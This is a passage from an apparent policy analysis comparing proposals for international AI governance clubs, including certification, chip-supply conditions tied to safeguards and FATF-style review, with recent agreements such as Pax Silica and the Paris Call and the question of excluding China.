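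An aircraft is also easy to turn away, since it carries a registration and needs a runway. If a furniture company in an uncertified country designs a chair with the help of a local AI model, a customs officer can't tell from the chair. The import rule could work for hosted models, whose sellers have contracts and customers, as they do under the EU's AI Act. It would do much less about published weights or AI that a manufacturer uses without mentioning it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

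Each government would supervise its own developers, so that foreign inspectors would not learn their training methods. This should make the plan easier for the United States and China to accept. But the organisation would depend heavily on an American regulator's account of OpenAI and a Chinese regulator's account of DeepSeek, and those are the developers that other countries worry about most.

### Who would gain by joining

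A small country with no frontier developer would give up little. Its main expense would be hiring scarce specialists, and the plan reduces that expense by letting the organisation inspect companies for any government that asks. The government would still punish offenders itself. In an invented example, a national regulator with 40 specialists at $150,000 each would spend $6 million a year on them, while 20 small countries sharing 100 specialists would pay $750,000 each.

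A small country might instead try to profit from refusing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, warns of a "compute haven", which would attract developers by regulating them lightly, as a tax haven attracts money. In the earlier example of money havens, the last one still refusing earned all the fees. A compute haven would find it harder to grow, because each new customer would need chips and the club's members make nearly all of them. Refusing would still suit a country that had already bought its chips, or whose companies mostly ran published models that needed few chips.

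Chip-producing allies such as South Korea or the Netherlands would be members, and the club would depend on their enforcing the rules at their own companies' expense. A hypothetical South Korean memory maker earns $10 billion a year, $1 billion of it from uncertified countries. If it can sell 80% of the output meant for those countries elsewhere on the same terms, the export ban costs it $200 million. The ban might cost almost nothing in a shortage and close to the full $1 billion in a glut.

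Once the other suppliers have stopped selling to uncertified buyers, the ally could charge those buyers more. Export control groups handle this with a "no undercut" policy, under which members do not sell what another member has refused to sell. The threat of losing a certificate would do little to enforce this policy on the Netherlands. If the Dutch government let ASML sell to an uncertified country, the other members would be supposed to cut off the Netherlands, but they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines elsewhere. Belfield attributes the allies' cooperation with today's chip controls to shared concern about China and to alliance politics, and a certification club would probably depend on the same motives.

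If a certificate brought access to chips, China would have the most to gain from it. But Trager and colleagues add in a footnote that a certificate would probably be necessary and not sufficient for access, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons.

This footnote could decide whether China joins. Suppose complying would cost China 0.5% of GDP, losing foreign chips would cost it 1.5%, and losing the club's markets for AI products would cost it 2%. Members would hesitate to block so much trade, so put the chance of that at 20%, for an expected loss of 0.4%. If the United States withholds the chips whatever China does, the certificate protects only that 0.4%, and China refuses. If the certificate cuts the chance of losing the chips from 90% to 10%, it protects another 1.2%, and China joins. (All these numbers are invented.)

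The United States restricts chips partly to stay ahead of China militarily, so this would require it to give something up. An American government could reasonably prefer keeping that lead to accepting a Chinese promise about safety that it could not easily check.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield proposes a simpler bargain. An International AI Agency would set and monitor safeguards, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant. He borrows this from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

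His plan has no import ban, so nobody would have to trace which AI was used to make an imported product such as a chair. Countries that complied could buy the chips, which the certification plan does not guarantee, according to its footnote.

He would build the system in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity and record it in a register, which could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Audits would follow, then security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the last stage. Governments could therefore start on the register, which they want anyway to stop smuggling, without first agreeing on a safety rule.

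Belfield argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions behind the financial clubs. He cites the small number of companies at each step of chipmaking as evidence of hubs. He thinks outsiders would stay dependent because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. He also expects monitoring to be manageable because frontier training takes huge, visible sites and only a handful of companies can afford it.

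Some of this has become outdated since 2024. He described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI's later median estimate was that it supplied about a third of China's compute. He also assumed that progress would continue to come largely from more compute, and said his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. The compute needed for a given ability is falling severalfold a year, so withholding chips delays outsiders more than it stops them.

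Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fears of espionage. He says China could still regain access to chips under the agreement if others could verify its assurances. China would then have to accept monitoring by an agency of its rivals, under rules it had no vote on. Countries outside FATF accept similar terms, but none of them is China's size. Belfield concedes that the agreement could look unfair to others too, and that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

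### The case for copying FATF

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. She once chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's authority against money laundering. She argues that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. She sees banks as a closer comparison because they compete across borders and no single bank can contain the risks.

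Belfield's comparison fits the training of frontier models better, because training takes a large site that inspectors can find. Everyday use of the models is closer to banking, as Ansari also concluded.

In Wagman's plan, governments would first agree on broad norms and turn them into criteria based on results, because detailed technical rules would be obsolete within months. Panels of public and private experts would judge companies and countries. Those that met the criteria would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face increasingly serious consequences. She calls an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20, a group of large economies, both rich and emerging.

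Her experience is good evidence that rivals can agree on a system of review. But she doesn't show that countries outside the coalition would depend on its AI markets, or estimate what the panels would cost. She also cites FATF's framework for cryptocurrency as a success and says more than 120 countries have adopted it, but FATF's evaluators rated only 52 of 149 jurisdictions as largely compliant or better.

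Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to an appeal from AI executives at the Évian summit in June. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter". Developers have an interest in a single set of rules because it is cheaper to follow than several.

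Brookings recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is compulsory. The standards it proposes deal largely with competition, such as whether smaller developers can get computing power. Such standards might appeal to outsiders but would do little to prevent a dangerous training run.

The Brookings article bases its argument for enforcement on FATF and the Basel Committee, but gets some of the history wrong. The central bank governors of the G-10 founded the Committee in 1974, not G7 leaders after the 2008 financial crisis, as the article says. Only Basel III came after the crisis. The Committee took 14 years to finish its first capital accord, which suggests that building such a body takes longer than the article implies. Only three countries are on FATF's black list, while many more fall short of individual standards, so the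 article is also wrong to equate non-compliance with blacklisting.

| Proposal | Hubs | Dependence on access | Cheap monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Assumed for chips, with brief evidence | Argued from the size of members' markets, but not estimated | Argued from national regulators and shared inspectors, but not costed |
| Belfield | Argued from the number of suppliers | Argued from how fast chips age | Argued from the size and small number of training sites |
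| Wagman | Not required, since a broad coalition takes their place | Assumed | Assumed |
| Brookings | Asserted, since a few companies control AI | Asserted | Assumed |

### What governments have agreed so far

Pax Silica is the arrangement with the most control over chips. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. The EU and several European states joined in June 2026. Members aim to secure their supplies of minerals, chips and other AI inputs. Together they could deny an outsider nearly everything needed to train a frontier model, but they have not agreed on a safety rule for outsiders to follow.

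The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 addresses safety. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion.

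Developers promised to disclose what their models can do, to support independent testing "where appropriate", and to be able to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. That last promise covers a stage of development that the EU's AI Act may not cover. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds nothing in a country whose authorities have set none.

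Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. The signatories did agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a common format. If they do so, a later club could compare developers more easily.

Three weeks later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what governments would agree: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement mentions no penalty. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

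Britain wants this agreement before it passes an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), but under the certification plan it could not get a certificate without one. Seeking international agreement first could still work, since the Federal Reserve also sought an international capital standard before it could win agreement at home. But the Fed had leverage from New York's financial markets, and Britain has no comparable leverage over AI.

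| Arrangement | Safety rule | Check | Penalty | Binds a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | None | None for safety | None for safety | No |
| Paris Call | Broad promises, with standards left to each country | Independent testing "where appropriate" | None | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Four principles, with standards to follow | Independent experts | None announced | No |
| American-led standards body (proposed) | Not yet written | Not specified | Not specified | No |

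Japan and Britain belong to Pax Silica and have signed the Paris Call, so they could propose linking chip supplies to safety standards. At Évian, G7 leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models, which could serve as a reward. No government has yet combined a rule and a reward in one agreement.

### A club without China

The obvious objection to a club of American allies is that it would exclude China, whose developers publish the best open-weight models. An attacker could use one of these models against a member's hospitals, whatever rules the members' own developers followed. Members would also worry that the club's rules would slow them down while China caught up. Wagman argues that no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China accepts a comparable commitment.

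The risk that a club without China would fall behind depends on how long its rules delay American releases. A three-week delay to each release for safety testing would use up about a tenth of the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI estimated, while a year-long pause would use up all of it. The club could therefore require testing and incident reports without much risk of falling behind, but probably not a long halt to training.

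Exclusion also gives countries a reason to build alternatives, as Belfield concedes. A new club would change little for China, because American chip controls have already given it that reason. The risk is greater with countries such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, which would rather buy Nvidia's chips. Huawei has few chips to spare for them now, but a club that made its certificate too hard to get would push them towards buying from Huawei later.

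Trager and colleagues say that a few allies can agree faster and share more information with one another than a larger group can, though a small club has less legitimacy with outsiders. They add that a small club could make a broad agreement easier to reach, because governments that hold out would know the club could go ahead without them. This is Gruber's mechanism again, so late joiners may still lose out. They also suggest combining a modest worldwide standard with stricter rules among allies.

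If talks include everyone and decisions need consensus, the United States and China can each block any penalty that might apply to them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) nevertheless argues that Britain needs both to take part. A small group doesn't guarantee a strict rule either. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed on no penalties, even without the two largest AI powers among them.

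The financial clubs offer precedents for both admitting important countries later and including them from the start. China joined FATF in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009, years after their founders had written the main rules. But FATF's founding members included the countries most likely to oppose its rules, such as Switzerland and Luxembourg. Rules on publishing dangerous models need China early, while a rule on testing hosted models could begin without it.

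Waiting also poses a risk for an AI club that it did not pose for the financial clubs. New York and London remained central while China stayed outside those clubs, so membership was still valuable when China joined. Access to foreign chips will be worth less to China once Huawei can make enough of its own, so a club that plans to offer China chips in return for safeguards has limited time to do so.
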